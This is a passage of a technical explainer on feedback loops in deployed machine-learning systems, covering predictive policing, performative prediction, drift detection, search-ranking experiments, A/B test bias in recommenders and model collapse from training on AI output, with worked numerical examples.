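Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. If reports and patrol records count equally, and reports follow the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' equations give B a long-run share of about 54 per cent in the 10 and 11 per cent example, close to the ideal 52. The error is larger where crime rates differ more. For the two Oakland districts above, the share is about 66 per cent instead of 61. Reports therefore remove most of the error in this model, though Ensign and colleagues are right that they don't remove the loop entirely. They suspect that this result depends partly on the assumption that reports are accurate.

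### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records from a district in proportion to how often police go there. If A gets 90 per cent of the visits, the force drops 90 per cent of the incidents that officers find in A and 10 per cent of those they find in B. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after finding a crime and adding a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. A then gains balls at the rate p × λA × (1 − p), and B at the rate (1 − p) × λB × p. The shares cancel, so the balls arrive in the ratio λA to λB. A force could instead keep every record and give it less weight the more often police visit the district. Pinterest's correction for the position effect works in a similar way.

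The method corrects the program's inputs, so a police force could use it without access to the code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used. They ran 300 simulations, each covering a year. Without the correction, the share of patrols varied wildly between runs and didn't approach the right level. With it, the share fluctuated around the right level but was still very noisy.

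Like Pinterest's correction, this one can't make up for missing records, so it doesn't help with a district that police never visit. It also assumes that an officer is equally likely to notice and record a given crime in either district. If officers record twice as much of the same behaviour in A, the corrected data will show A as having twice the crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might stop working without this assumption, and that there is considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime. Their model also holds crime rates fixed, so it leaves out deterrence, which would counteract the loop by reducing the number of incidents per visit in a heavily patrolled district.

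### What the theory needs to know

To apply the convergence theorem to the hypothetical lender, we would need a value for ε. The developer chooses the loss and can usually work out β and γ from it, but ε depends on how applicants behave. ε is also a maximum over all possible pairs of models. Comparing the data from two models the lender has used gives only a lower limit, because another pair might produce a larger response.

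In their 2026 survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues say they know of no work that has collected a distribution map from real deployments. To collect one, researchers would have to release many models and record the data that followed each one, which could be expensive or unethical. The map would cover only the models they tried. Most experiments instead take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond. These experiments can show whether an algorithm works under that rule, but not whether people follow it.

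According to the survey, repeated retraining is also probably not a practical way to find a stable model unless a company can simulate people's responses cheaply. A navigation company might see traffic adjust within hours, but a bank may have to wait years after each round of retraining to learn who defaults.

Slow responses are a further problem because the original theory assumes that the data adjust fully to each model. Researchers have extended it to cases where the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. In one such extension, only part of the population responds in each period. If half of the coin's response arrives each period, the first retraining gives θ = 0.225 instead of 0.25. The model still ends up at 0.267, but measuring the feedback after one period would give ε = 0.125, half its real value. The survey reports that retraining still converges in this setting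 if the data respond weakly enough to both the model and their own past. The bound on the distance between the stable and the optimal model becomes looser by a factor of 1/(1 − ε).

Other companies' models can matter even more. Suppose three firms publish forecasts of the same coin, and each forecast adds 0.25θX to the coin's bias. A firm that varied only its own forecast would measure an ε of 0.25 and expect the loop to settle. But when all three retrain together, their combined feedback is 0.75. θ rises from 0.2 to 0.35 to 0.46, and after the next retraining the coin lands heads every time X is +1. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe research on several models that share one population, in which retraining converges under some conditions and becomes chaotic under others. A lender can therefore test its own model carefully and still misjudge the loop, because other banks lend to the same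 people.

The theorem's conditions also exclude most neural networks, the type of model behind current language and recommendation systems, because their loss isn't strongly convex in θ. For such models, some results in the survey guarantee only that retraining approaches a point where the slope of the loss is close to zero. Others measure the response to a model's outputs instead of its parameters, which makes the convexity condition easier for a neural network to meet. This approach is also more realistic, since applicants see the bank's decisions and not its model's parameters.

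### Detecting drift that a system causes itself

A company that can't calculate ε might still want to know whether its model is changing its data at all. Standard drift detectors raise an alarm when incoming data change, but they don't identify the cause. A lender's applicants could change because of its model or because a local factory has closed.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method that works like an experiment. For a while, the system stops using its model and assigns predictions in a fixed pattern. A lender could divide applicants into income bands, approve everyone in some bands and reject everyone in the others, then swap the two after 1,000 applications. If approvals attract similar applicants, applications from the approved bands should increase during each period,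 and the growth should move to the other bands after the swap. A change with an outside cause, such as a factory closure, wouldn't normally follow that schedule. The method compares the first and last 100 cases of each period, then tests statistically whether correctly and incorrectly labelled cases changed in frequency by different amounts.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. In streams where each prediction made similar cases less common, it detected strong effects in 94 to 100 per cent of runs and a weaker one in half of them. It detected the weakest effect in only 4 per cent of runs, below its 10 per cent rate of false alarms in streams with no effect. Across all the experiments, it raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs, although the researchers had set the test's threshold at 1 per cent. They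 consider the results promising, but a company would need to repeat the test before relying on a positive result.

Watching the error rate isn't enough, because a feedback loop can make a model more accurate, as in the coin example, where the error fell from 0.190 to 0.179. For this reason DDM, a standard detector that looks for rising errors, found nothing in any of the simulations. ADWIN, another standard detector, looks for changes in the data themselves. It outperformed the new method when paired with a model that caused drift, but it would also have raised an alarm for changes that the model didn't cause.

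Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset with known self-caused drift, so they added simulated feedback to three existing ones. Detection was nearly perfect for loan applications and water quality, except at the weakest setting. It failed completely for credit card fraud, where only 0.172 per cent of cases were fraudulent. This is a serious limitation because many outcomes that companies want to predict are rare.

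The researchers conclude that a company has to run the test before its system settles. When they let an ordinary model handle a quarter of the cases, detection dropped noticeably, because that model soon brought the data to a stable state with no more drift to find. A lender that has been retraining for years may therefore be too late. The test also requires deliberate mistakes, so the lender would have to turn down people it expected to repay and lend to people it expected to default.

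## Measuring the influence of ranking and recommendation systems

Ranking systems are easier to experiment on than lenders, because a website only has to swap two results and compare the clicks. This measures a ranking's immediate effect on what people click. The ranking's effect on later rankings is harder to measure, because those also depend on what other algorithms and users add to the same log.

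### How a ranking shapes its own training data

Suppose a site shows two articles, A and B, one above the other. Each appeals to 10 per cent of the people who look at it. Of all visitors, 70 per cent look at the top slot and 35 per cent look at the second. A happens to start on top, and 1,000 visits produce this log:

| Article | Slot | Visitors who look | Clicks | Clicks per visit | Clicks per visitor who looks |
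|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Top | 700 | 70 | 7% | 10% |
| B | Second | 350 | 35 | 3.5% | 10% |

A ranker trained on clicks per visit rates A as twice as popular and keeps it on top. The next 1,000 visits produce much the same log, so each retraining seems to confirm the last. If B had started on top, it would have had the same lead in the log. B can overtake A from the second slot only if it appeals to more than 20 per cent of the people who see it.

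The correction for this position effect divides each article's clicks by the chance that a visitor saw it. A click in the top slot counts as 1/0.7, or about 1.43 clicks, and one in the second slot as 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Both articles end up with 100 weighted clicks per 1,000 visits, which matches the true click rate of 10 per cent.

The result depends on estimating those chances correctly. If the site assumes that 50 per cent of visitors look at the second slot, it estimates B's appeal at 35/500, or 7 per cent, and A stays on top. B would need a true appeal of more than 14 per cent to overtake A. If the site assumes that only 25 per cent look, it estimates B's appeal at 14 per cent and moves B to the top. A is then in the second slot and gets the 14 per cent estimate from the next log, so a site that retrains only on its latest log will swap the two each time it retrains.

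The correction also makes estimates noisy for items far down the page. If 1 per cent of visitors look at a slot, an article there gets ten views from 1,000 visits. If ten views produce one click on average, one extra click would double the article's estimated appeal.

A site can measure how position affects clicks by showing articles A and B in random order for a while. Each article will get about twice as many clicks in the top slot as in the second, and the site needs only this ratio to rank the two correctly.

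### How much a platform can change

A swap measures the effect of one pair of slots. To describe a whole platform, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, ask how far a company could change people's behaviour or data by choosing a different algorithm. They define performative power as

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is a group of people, |U| is the number of people in it, and F is the set of algorithms that the company could use. The data on person u are z(u) under the current algorithm and would be z_f(u) under algorithm f. dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. The formula averages this distance over everyone in the group, and sup takes the largest value that any algorithm in F could cause. Performative power is therefore the total change that the company could cause, whereas sensitivity is a rate of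 change.

For the two-article site, z(u) could be a visitor's chances of clicking A, clicking B and clicking neither. These are now 7, 3.5 and 89.5 per cent, and would be 3.5, 7 and 89.5 per cent after a swap. The differences add up to 7 percentage points, so P is at least 0.07. It may be higher, because another algorithm could change the chances more. Hiding both articles, for example, would give 0.21.

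Studies of position effects usually report only the effect on the item that started on top, which here loses 3.5 points. Hardt and colleagues prove that this smaller number is also a lower bound on P if the company can swap the top two items for everyone at once and if what one person sees does not affect what another person clicks. The second condition fails if people send each other articles. The formula also compares algorithms at a single point in time, so it leaves out whatever later models learn from the changed clicks.

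This result lets an investigator reuse older studies. Hardt and colleagues use Narayanan and Kalyanam's study of search advertising, which found that an ad got 0.0048 more clicks per display in the first slot than in the second. Ads in the second slot averaged 0.0233 clicks per display, so moving up one place increased clicks by about 21 per cent.

A company with little performative power also has little to gain by steering people instead of learning about them. A model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L again measures how sharply the loss can respond to a change in the data. In the paper's economic model, performative power depends on how much more people value the service than the alternatives, and competition between two interchangeable firms can reduce it to zero. The economic model assumes that people always pick whichever firm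 offers them more, which seems optimistic for a search engine that many people use out of habit.

A high value of P doesn't establish harm, because a search engine can use the same power to demote a fraudulent shop or an honest one owned by a rival. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the measure to decide which markets to investigate further.

### An experiment on Google and Bing

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and shown its own in a prominent box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured, without access to Google's algorithm, how much such changes affect clicks.

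Participants installed a Chrome extension. Whenever they searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement to the results and then showed them, all in about 40 milliseconds. Participants who repeated a search got the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but never the search terms or the sites visited.

The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants. The researchers dropped each person's first four days of data, in case people behaved differently while still aware of being studied. They also dropped clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 of 56,971 clicks, almost 99 per cent of them on Google.

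| Change on Google | Result that loses clicks | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap first and second results | First | 44% |
| Swap first and third results | First | 63% |
| Swap second and third results | Second | 39% |
| Add shopping box | First | 23% |
| Add shopping box and ads | First | 44% |
| Swap first and second, add shopping box | First | 53% |
| Swap first and second, add shopping box and ads | First | 66% |

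In the first row, the top Google result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 per cent when it moved down one place. The last four rows cover only searches where Google would have shown a shopping box, about 3 per cent of the total. The extension couldn't add boxes or ads, so it hid them for some searches, and the researchers compared these with searches where they stayed visible. On Bing, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 53 per cent, but that figure is based on only about 500 clicks and is much less certain.

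Swapping the first and third results reduced the share of clicks on Google's first choice by 27 percentage points. If the outcome is whether someone clicks that result, Google's performative power is at least 0.27. The true value is probably higher, because the changes were deliberately mild. During its own investigation, the Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because users reacted to the poorer results.

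Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A ranker that ordered results by clicks would therefore have kept whichever of these arrangements it started with, as in the two-article example, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of them as close to performatively stable. Google's own order did contain information about quality, though, because its first choice drew more clicks in the top slot than its second or third choice did when placed there.

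The experiment measures the whole position effect, whatever its causes, because it records what people click. Some people click the first result because they trust the search engine to have put the best one there. A site that measured only where people look would miss this, and dividing clicks by the chance that a result was seen would leave the effect of that trust in the data.

The researchers recruited people they trusted, approaching them personally or by email, so the participants may not search as the general public does. The Commission's decision gives the finding some independent support, as it reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a result that moved down two places.

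To show how a regulator might use such numbers, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues work through a hypothetical shopping site. Google supplies 80 per cent of its referrals, and 70 per cent of those come while the site is among the top two results. They take the 66 per cent loss from the last row of the table and reduce it by a fifth to allow for second place, which gives about 53 per cent. They then multiply 0.8, 0.7 and 0.53 to estimate that Google could redirect roughly 30 per cent of the site's traffic. This estimate depends on two figures that the researchers assumed, the 70 per cent and the reduction of a fifth.

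### Why A/B tests can pick the wrong ranker

These experiments measure how a ranking affects clicks. A company choosing between two rankers also needs to know how well each will perform after learning from the clicks. A standard A/B test can fail to measure this if both rankers train on one shared log.

Suppose a news site has an old ranker that promotes only articles with many clicks and a new one that also tries out unfamiliar articles. Many of the unfamiliar articles are dull, which lowers satisfaction among the new ranker's readers by 1 point on average. But these readers' clicks show which unfamiliar articles are good, and either ranker can learn from that. Training a ranker only on data from the new ranker raises reader satisfaction by 4 points, while training it only on data from the old ranker raises satisfaction by 1. In a test that splits readers equally between the rankers, both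 learn from the same mixture of data, which raises satisfaction by 2.5 points.

| Situation | Benefit from data | Cost of trying articles | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the new ranker | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Everyone gets the old ranker | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New ranker in the test | 2.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Old ranker in the test | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The new ranker is 2 points better, but the test measures it as 1 point worse because only its readers bear the downside of exploration, while the old ranker's readers get half the benefit.

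This error is called symbiosis bias. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, describe it with an equation for the outcome Y of user i:

Y_i = β_a + δ_a M + Σ_j w_ij γ_ab.

Here a is the algorithm that user i gets and b is the one that user j gets. β_a is the algorithm's basic performance, M is the number of items it can recommend, and δ_a is the benefit of each extra item. The weight w_ij represents how much user j's behaviour informs user i's recommendations, and γ_ab is how useful data from algorithm b are to algorithm a. If half the users get each algorithm, the test's error is approximately

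(W/2)(γ₀₀ + γ₁₀ − γ₁₁ − γ₀₁),

where W is the average user's total weight, 1 is the new algorithm and 0 is the old. With the news site's numbers and W = 1, this is (1 + 1 − 4 − 4)/2 = −3, the gap between the true +2 and the measured −1.

Brennan and colleagues want a test to include the feedback loop within each algorithm, since that loop will still exist after launch, but to block feedback between the two algorithms. It is difficult to keep the first while blocking the second. Feedback between the test groups may also help explain why Pinterest's TransAct ranker brought a larger gain after its full release than in its test.

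### Keeping the two rankers apart

The simplest remedy is to train each ranker only on clicks from its own users, which Brennan and colleagues call a data-diverted experiment. In their model, this halves the benefit from data because each ranker has half as many users to learn from. The news site would measure 4/2 − 1 = 1 for the new ranker and 1/2 for the old one. The test now identifies the better ranker but measures its advantage as 0.5 instead of 2.

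A stricter version also divides the articles at random, so that each ranker can recommend only articles from its own half. This blocks more of the leakage but leaves both rankers with fewer articles to choose from, which may reduce one ranker's performance more than the other's.

The third design assigns each cluster of similar users, such as the users in one country, to one of the two rankers. Both rankers can still train on all the data. The design works because clicks in Japan have little effect on what a ranker shows readers in Portugal. The news site would measure the correct 2 points if no learning crossed between clusters, but 1.4 if a fifth of the learning did.

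Brennan and colleagues compared the designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, in which ten new items arrived in each of 100 periods. They tested four algorithms in pairs. One had perfect information about each user's tastes, one recommended at random, and two relied on similarities between items or between users. The ordinary test was biased in most cases, and in the worst it overstated how often users followed an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. All three alternatives reduced the bias on average in the main setting. Dividing both users and items worked best and clustering worked least well, although clustering avoided the new errors that come from having less data or fewer items.

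In a test on a large commercial recommender, a new algorithm promoted recently published content in some countries but not in others. In the untreated countries, engagement with recent content rose more where people's tastes overlapped strongly with those in the treated countries. Brennan and colleagues infer that clicks from the treated countries had entered the shared training data and changed recommendations elsewhere. The treated countries showed almost no such pattern, which fits the idea that only the algorithm that explored less benefited from the other's data.

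This is weaker evidence than a randomised result, because nobody randomly assigned how much the countries overlapped with one another. Countries with similar tastes might have taken to the same new releases during the test even without the recommender. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous. The comparison makes the leak plausible in a real system, but a company couldn't use it to estimate the bias in its own tests.

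### Weighting the shared data

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes keeping the shared log but weighting its entries differently for each algorithm. An extra model estimates the probability that each entry came from the new algorithm's group. If users are split equally and 80 per cent of the entries for long videos came from the new algorithm's group, each of those entries gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when the new algorithm's model trains on it and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when the old one's does. An entry that was equally likely to come from either group gets a weight of 1 for both models, so this method wastes less data than keeping separate logs.

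Si tested the method on a simulated video site that ranked videos by a mixture of two predictions, whether a user would finish a video and how long the user would stay. The two algorithms differed only in how much importance they gave to finishing. Each test had 1.28 million users, and Si ran it 100 times. He also ran tests in which both groups had exactly the same algorithm, called A/A tests, where a sound method should report a difference only about 5 per cent of the time. These are the results for the share of short videos that the site recommended:

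| Training during the test | Average error | Spread between runs | False alarms in A/A tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log | 1.8 points | 0.2 points | 4% |
| No retraining | 1.1 points | 0.1 points | 6% |
| Separate logs | −0.3 points | 1.5 points | 94% |
| Weighted log | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 45% |

The weighted log had the smallest average error, but a company using it with the usual statistical test would often find differences that don't exist. The test assumes that users are independent. When two models are trained separately, an early chance difference changes what each recommends and therefore what it learns next, so two copies of the same algorithm can diverge. For separate logs, the usual formula gave an uncertainty of 0.1 points, but results varied by 1.5 points between runs.

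The weighted log produced false alarms less often on the site's other two measures, at 9 and 11 per cent. Si concludes that the method needs better ways to estimate uncertainty. Until those exist, a company could first run an A/A test to see how much the results of identical algorithms differ on its own site.

With separate logs, the average error grew to −1.9 points when only 20 per cent of users got the new algorithm, as is common early in a test. That is about as large as the shared log's error of 1.7 points, but in the opposite direction. Companies also have reason to prefer shared data because they run many tests at once, and separate logs would require them to train and store extra models for each.

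### When a shared test still finds the better ranker

A company may not need to know the size of an improvement if it can trust the test to identify the better algorithm. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) study when a test can be trusted to do this. They model the algorithm as a multi-armed bandit, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives only that option's result. In their example, a platform recommends a cleaning company to each user, who hires it and rates it. An algorithm's regret is how much lower its total rating is than if it had always recommended the best cleaning company.

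A greedy algorithm always recommends the company with the highest average rating so far. If the best company gets a poor first rating, the algorithm may never recommend it again, so when used on its own, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users, T. An ε-greedy algorithm (this ε is unrelated to sensitivity) sometimes recommends a random company, but less often as ratings accumulate. With the best setting, its expected regret grows only in proportion to the logarithm of T.

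The ranking reverses when the greedy and ε-greedy algorithms share data. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive, because it learns from the ε-greedy algorithm's continued testing of companies. The ε-greedy algorithm's regret keeps growing because it still runs those trials. A company that ran this test for long enough would expect to choose the greedy algorithm and then see it get stuck after launch, when no other algorithm was exploring.

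The test gives the right answer when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. Its random picks make its own users less satisfied, and sharing the data doesn't hide that. Li and colleagues prove this for ε-greedy algorithms and for another common family, which favours options with uncertain ratings. They therefore advise companies to ask why the losing algorithm might be worse. If the apparent winner explores less, the result needs further checking.

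They also propose a check that works when a company launches a new algorithm by gradually increasing its traffic, as many do. If sending more users to the apparent winner makes the average result across all users worse, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm. At the news site, the old ranker looked better when readers were split equally, and average satisfaction was 2. Giving it 90 per cent of readers would lower the average to 1.2, because there would be fewer explorers to learn from. The site would have to rule out other causes of the decline, such as a quiet week for news.

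The proofs assume that each option has a fixed average quality and that all users share the same tastes, but real readers' tastes differ and news goes out of date. Li and colleagues show which way the error is likely to go, but not how often tests at real companies have picked the wrong algorithm.

### Whether loops make people's choices more alike

Training a recommender on behaviour that its earlier recommendations influenced, known as "algorithmic confounding", might also change what a whole audience consumes. The best-known simulation of this is in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017).

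*T-RECS* (2021), a paper on software for simulating recommenders, describes an experiment in which each simulated user gets a list of the items the model expects to suit them best, with new items mixed in at random. The user picks one item based on its position in the list and imperfect knowledge of how enjoyable each item would be. The simulation runs both with a model that trains only once and with one that retrains repeatedly on users' choices from its lists. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the feedback loop from the effect of having recommendations at all.

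Chaney and colleagues found that the feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike without a corresponding gain in how much they enjoyed what they chose. Some similarity would be harmless, since many people like the same things, but the increase was larger than it would have been if every user had received recommendations that perfectly matched their tastes. The loop also strengthened the recommender's effect on which items became popular overall.

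These results depend on how the simulated users behave. The loop is stronger when users rely heavily on the order of the list and weaker when they often find items independently. The search experiment gives a realistic value for how much users rely on order, at least for Google. None of the work discussed here provides a comparable measurement of how much of the similarity among real users comes from repeated retraining.

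### What short experiments can show

Experiments on people have found smaller effects than the simulations might suggest, although they usually measure something else. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (PNAS, 2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues built a YouTube-like site, filled it with real YouTube videos and gave participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the slanted recommendations had little effect on policy opinions.

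This is good evidence against the claim that a session of slanted recommendations substantially changes most people's political opinions. It doesn't contradict the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, which was about how similar people's choices become, because people could all watch the same videos without changing their opinions.

A short study also can't show whether small effects accumulate. Suppose each week of slanted recommendations moves an opinion by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, which would be very hard to detect. If every shift lasts, the total after a year is 5.2 points. If half of the accumulated shift fades each week, the total levels off at about 0.2 points. A one-week study would measure the same shift in both cases.

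An experiment like this also doesn't measure the effect on training data. A few thousand participants on a separate site don't change what YouTube's recommender learns. A slant in YouTube's own recommendations would affect what its whole audience clicks on, and those clicks would then affect the next model. The search experiment has the same limitation. It assumes that rearranging one page doesn't affect how someone behaves in later searches, which is reasonable for occasional small swaps but less so for a lasting change to the rankings.

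### Rankers that prefer AI-written text

A ranker can favour one kind of text before anyone has clicked on it. Search systems increasingly use neural networks to judge whether a page matches a query, and some of these networks appear to favour text from language models. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote human-written passages while keeping the meaning, and both versions went into the same search collection. Neural systems tended to rank the rewritten version higher, while older systems that match keywords did not.

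A later paper from some of the same researchers, *Perplexity Trap* (2025), attributes the preference to predictability. Language models tend to produce text that other language models can easily predict, and the neural rankers score such text too highly even when it is no more relevant. But rewriting can also make a passage clearer, so a comparison is fair only if people judge the two versions equally useful.

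The preference matters more if it enters a click log. Suppose a ranker puts the AI version first in 60 of 100 pairs of equally good articles, and readers look at the two slots at the rates in the first example. Over 1,000 visits to each pair, the AI versions average 56 clicks and the human versions 49. If a new ranker learned only a general preference for one kind of text from these totals, the AI versions would have a modest advantage, with 53 per cent of the clicks to 47. If it learned about each article separately, whichever version had been on top would have twice as many clicks as the other, and the ranker would keep the order in all 100 pairs.

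Dividing by the chance of being seen would remove this advantage from the log, since readers like both versions equally. It wouldn't change the original preference, which comes from how the neural network scores text. To detect that preference, a site would have to compare the ranker's scores for pairs of articles that people consider equally useful, before showing either article to readers.

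## Checking what repeated training on AI output does to models

A language model learns only from its training data, so if an earlier model wrote that data, the new model can't learn what the earlier one left out. Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of quality, when developers repeatedly train new models on earlier models' outputs. Researchers disagree about how likely it is, partly because they assume different things about the rest of the training data and partly because they define collapse differently.

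### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a phrase appears in 1 of every 1,000 texts that people write. A developer collects 1,000 of these texts at random and trains a model that copies the frequencies in its data perfectly. The chance that none of the collected texts contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In that case the model never writes the phrase, and a successor trained only on the model's texts can't learn it.

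Even if the sample contains the phrase, it may appear in two or three texts instead of one. The next model copies that frequency, and the next sample then varies around the new frequency and not the original one. Nothing pulls the phrase back to its true frequency, so the errors add up. If each generation trains on 1,000 texts from the one before, the chance of losing the phrase grows like this:

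| Generations | Chance that the phrase has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

If people used 1,000 different phrases of this rarity, about 840 of them would be gone after ten generations. The remaining phrases would each be about six times as common as before, so the total number of times such phrases appear in the text would stay roughly the same. Someone who counted only that total wouldn't notice the loss.

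A larger sample is less likely to miss this phrase, but it can still miss rarer ones. In a sample of 10,000 texts, the chance of missing this phrase is less than 1 in 20,000, but the chance of missing a phrase that people use once in 10,000 texts is 37 per cent.

### The original experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) distinguishes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

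The paper identifies three sources of error. The first is sampling error, which comes from training on a finite sample, as in the phrase example. The second is a model that is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. The third is a training procedure that doesn't find the best fit. The paper shows that sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse if each model learns only from the one before it, until eventually every output is the same. In the example, the phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up in every text and otherwise disappears.

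The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. They then had the model continue every passage in the collection and trained the next model on those continuations. They repeated this over several generations and ran each experiment five times.

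When later generations trained without any original text, they lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means that perplexity rose by that much, since the model trained on real text already scored 34. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, but the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, and the damage was minor. That version also made twice as many passes over the data, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

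The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but its conditions were harsh. The researchers discarded most or all of the real text and generated the new text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of picking one at random. Beam search leaves out unlikely wording however many texts the model writes, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from replacing the data.

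### What happens when developers keep the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that collapse depends on discarding the real data, which developers have little reason to do. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the newest model wrote a collection of the same size. The researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones in one version of the experiment and kept both in the other.

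Replacing the stories made every model worse at predicting held-out stories from the original collection. When the stories accumulated, the models stayed as good or improved. Models trained on the accumulated stories also had more data, so the researchers tried replacing the stories with equally large sets of purely synthetic ones. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. With replacement, the error after n rounds is cn. With accumulation, it is

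c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ cπ²/6.

Here c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the amount of noise in the data, d is the number of inputs, and T is the number of examples added each round. By round i, the newest data are only 1/i of the total, so their noise moves the model by 1/i as much as it would alone. The error depends on the square of that movement, which gives 1/i². The table shows the error as a multiple of c:

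| Round | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

At round 100, real data are only 1 per cent of the accumulated total, yet the error has almost stopped growing. In the phrase example, an original text that contains the phrase would stay in the training data, so the phrase might become a smaller share of the data but couldn't disappear from it. If the original sample had missed the phrase, keeping that sample wouldn't bring the phrase back.

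Results varied more on other kinds of data. A model of molecular shapes held steady over eight rounds of accumulation, but a model that generated faces slowly got worse. Its images still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. This resembles early collapse, although Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as a large improvement over replacement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so it didn't test whether the models kept the rarer features of human writing.

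Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, and they show that accumulation prevents it in linear regression. But their limit still allows the error to reach π²/6 times its first-round level, an increase of 64 per cent. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses a stricter standard, under which any lasting error from synthetic data counts as collapse. In its linear model, synthetic data cause such error unless their share of the training data shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible, and a developer needs both, because a series of models can avoid getting steadily worse and still be worse than models trained on real data alone.

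Accumulation doesn't protect every model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data goes to zero, given standard technical assumptions and enough samples in each round. The paper also constructs cases that violate those assumptions, where models collapse arbitrarily fast despite accumulation. These cases are artificial, but they show that a proof for one type of model doesn't automatically apply to another.

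### One real data point

A result that *Physical Review Letters* published in 2026 seems to make prevention much easier. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, the preprint of that paper, studied exponential families, a class of models in which the probability of an output s is

f(s|θ) = exp(Σₐ θₐφₐ(s)) / Z(θ).

Each φₐ(s) is a feature of the output, such as a count, and θₐ is its weight. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The paper's three examples are far simpler than a language model. The Ising model describes a set of switches that can influence one another, the random energy model gives every arrangement of the switches its own weight, and the Poisson distribution describes counts.

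Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such a model, makes its average for each feature match the average in the data. The next sample's average differs slightly by chance, and the next model is fitted to match it. Jangjoo and colleagues prove that if all the data come from the model, the averages keep drifting at random until the features no longer vary. In simulations of independent switches, the number of rounds this took grew roughly in proportion to the sample size. If the same were true of a language model with billions of training documents, sampling error alone would take an enormous number of rounds to cause complete collapse, though rare phrases would disappear much sooner.

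Adding one real example in each round can prevent complete collapse, however much synthetic data the model also gets. With M synthetic examples per round, the real example pulls the model back by an amount proportional to 1/M, and the variance of the model's random movement is also proportional to 1/M. More synthetic data therefore weakens both, so the real example keeps its long-run influence. In a simulation with ten switches and 50 synthetic examples per round, one real example per round prevented collapse.

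But a model can avoid complete collapse and still lose most rare content. Suppose that, in the phrase example, a developer adds one new human text to the model's 1,000 texts each round. A human text with the phrase arrives about once every 1,000 rounds, so the loss isn't permanent, but the phrase usually disappears again within a few rounds. By the paper's formula, it would be missing about 99 per cent of the time.

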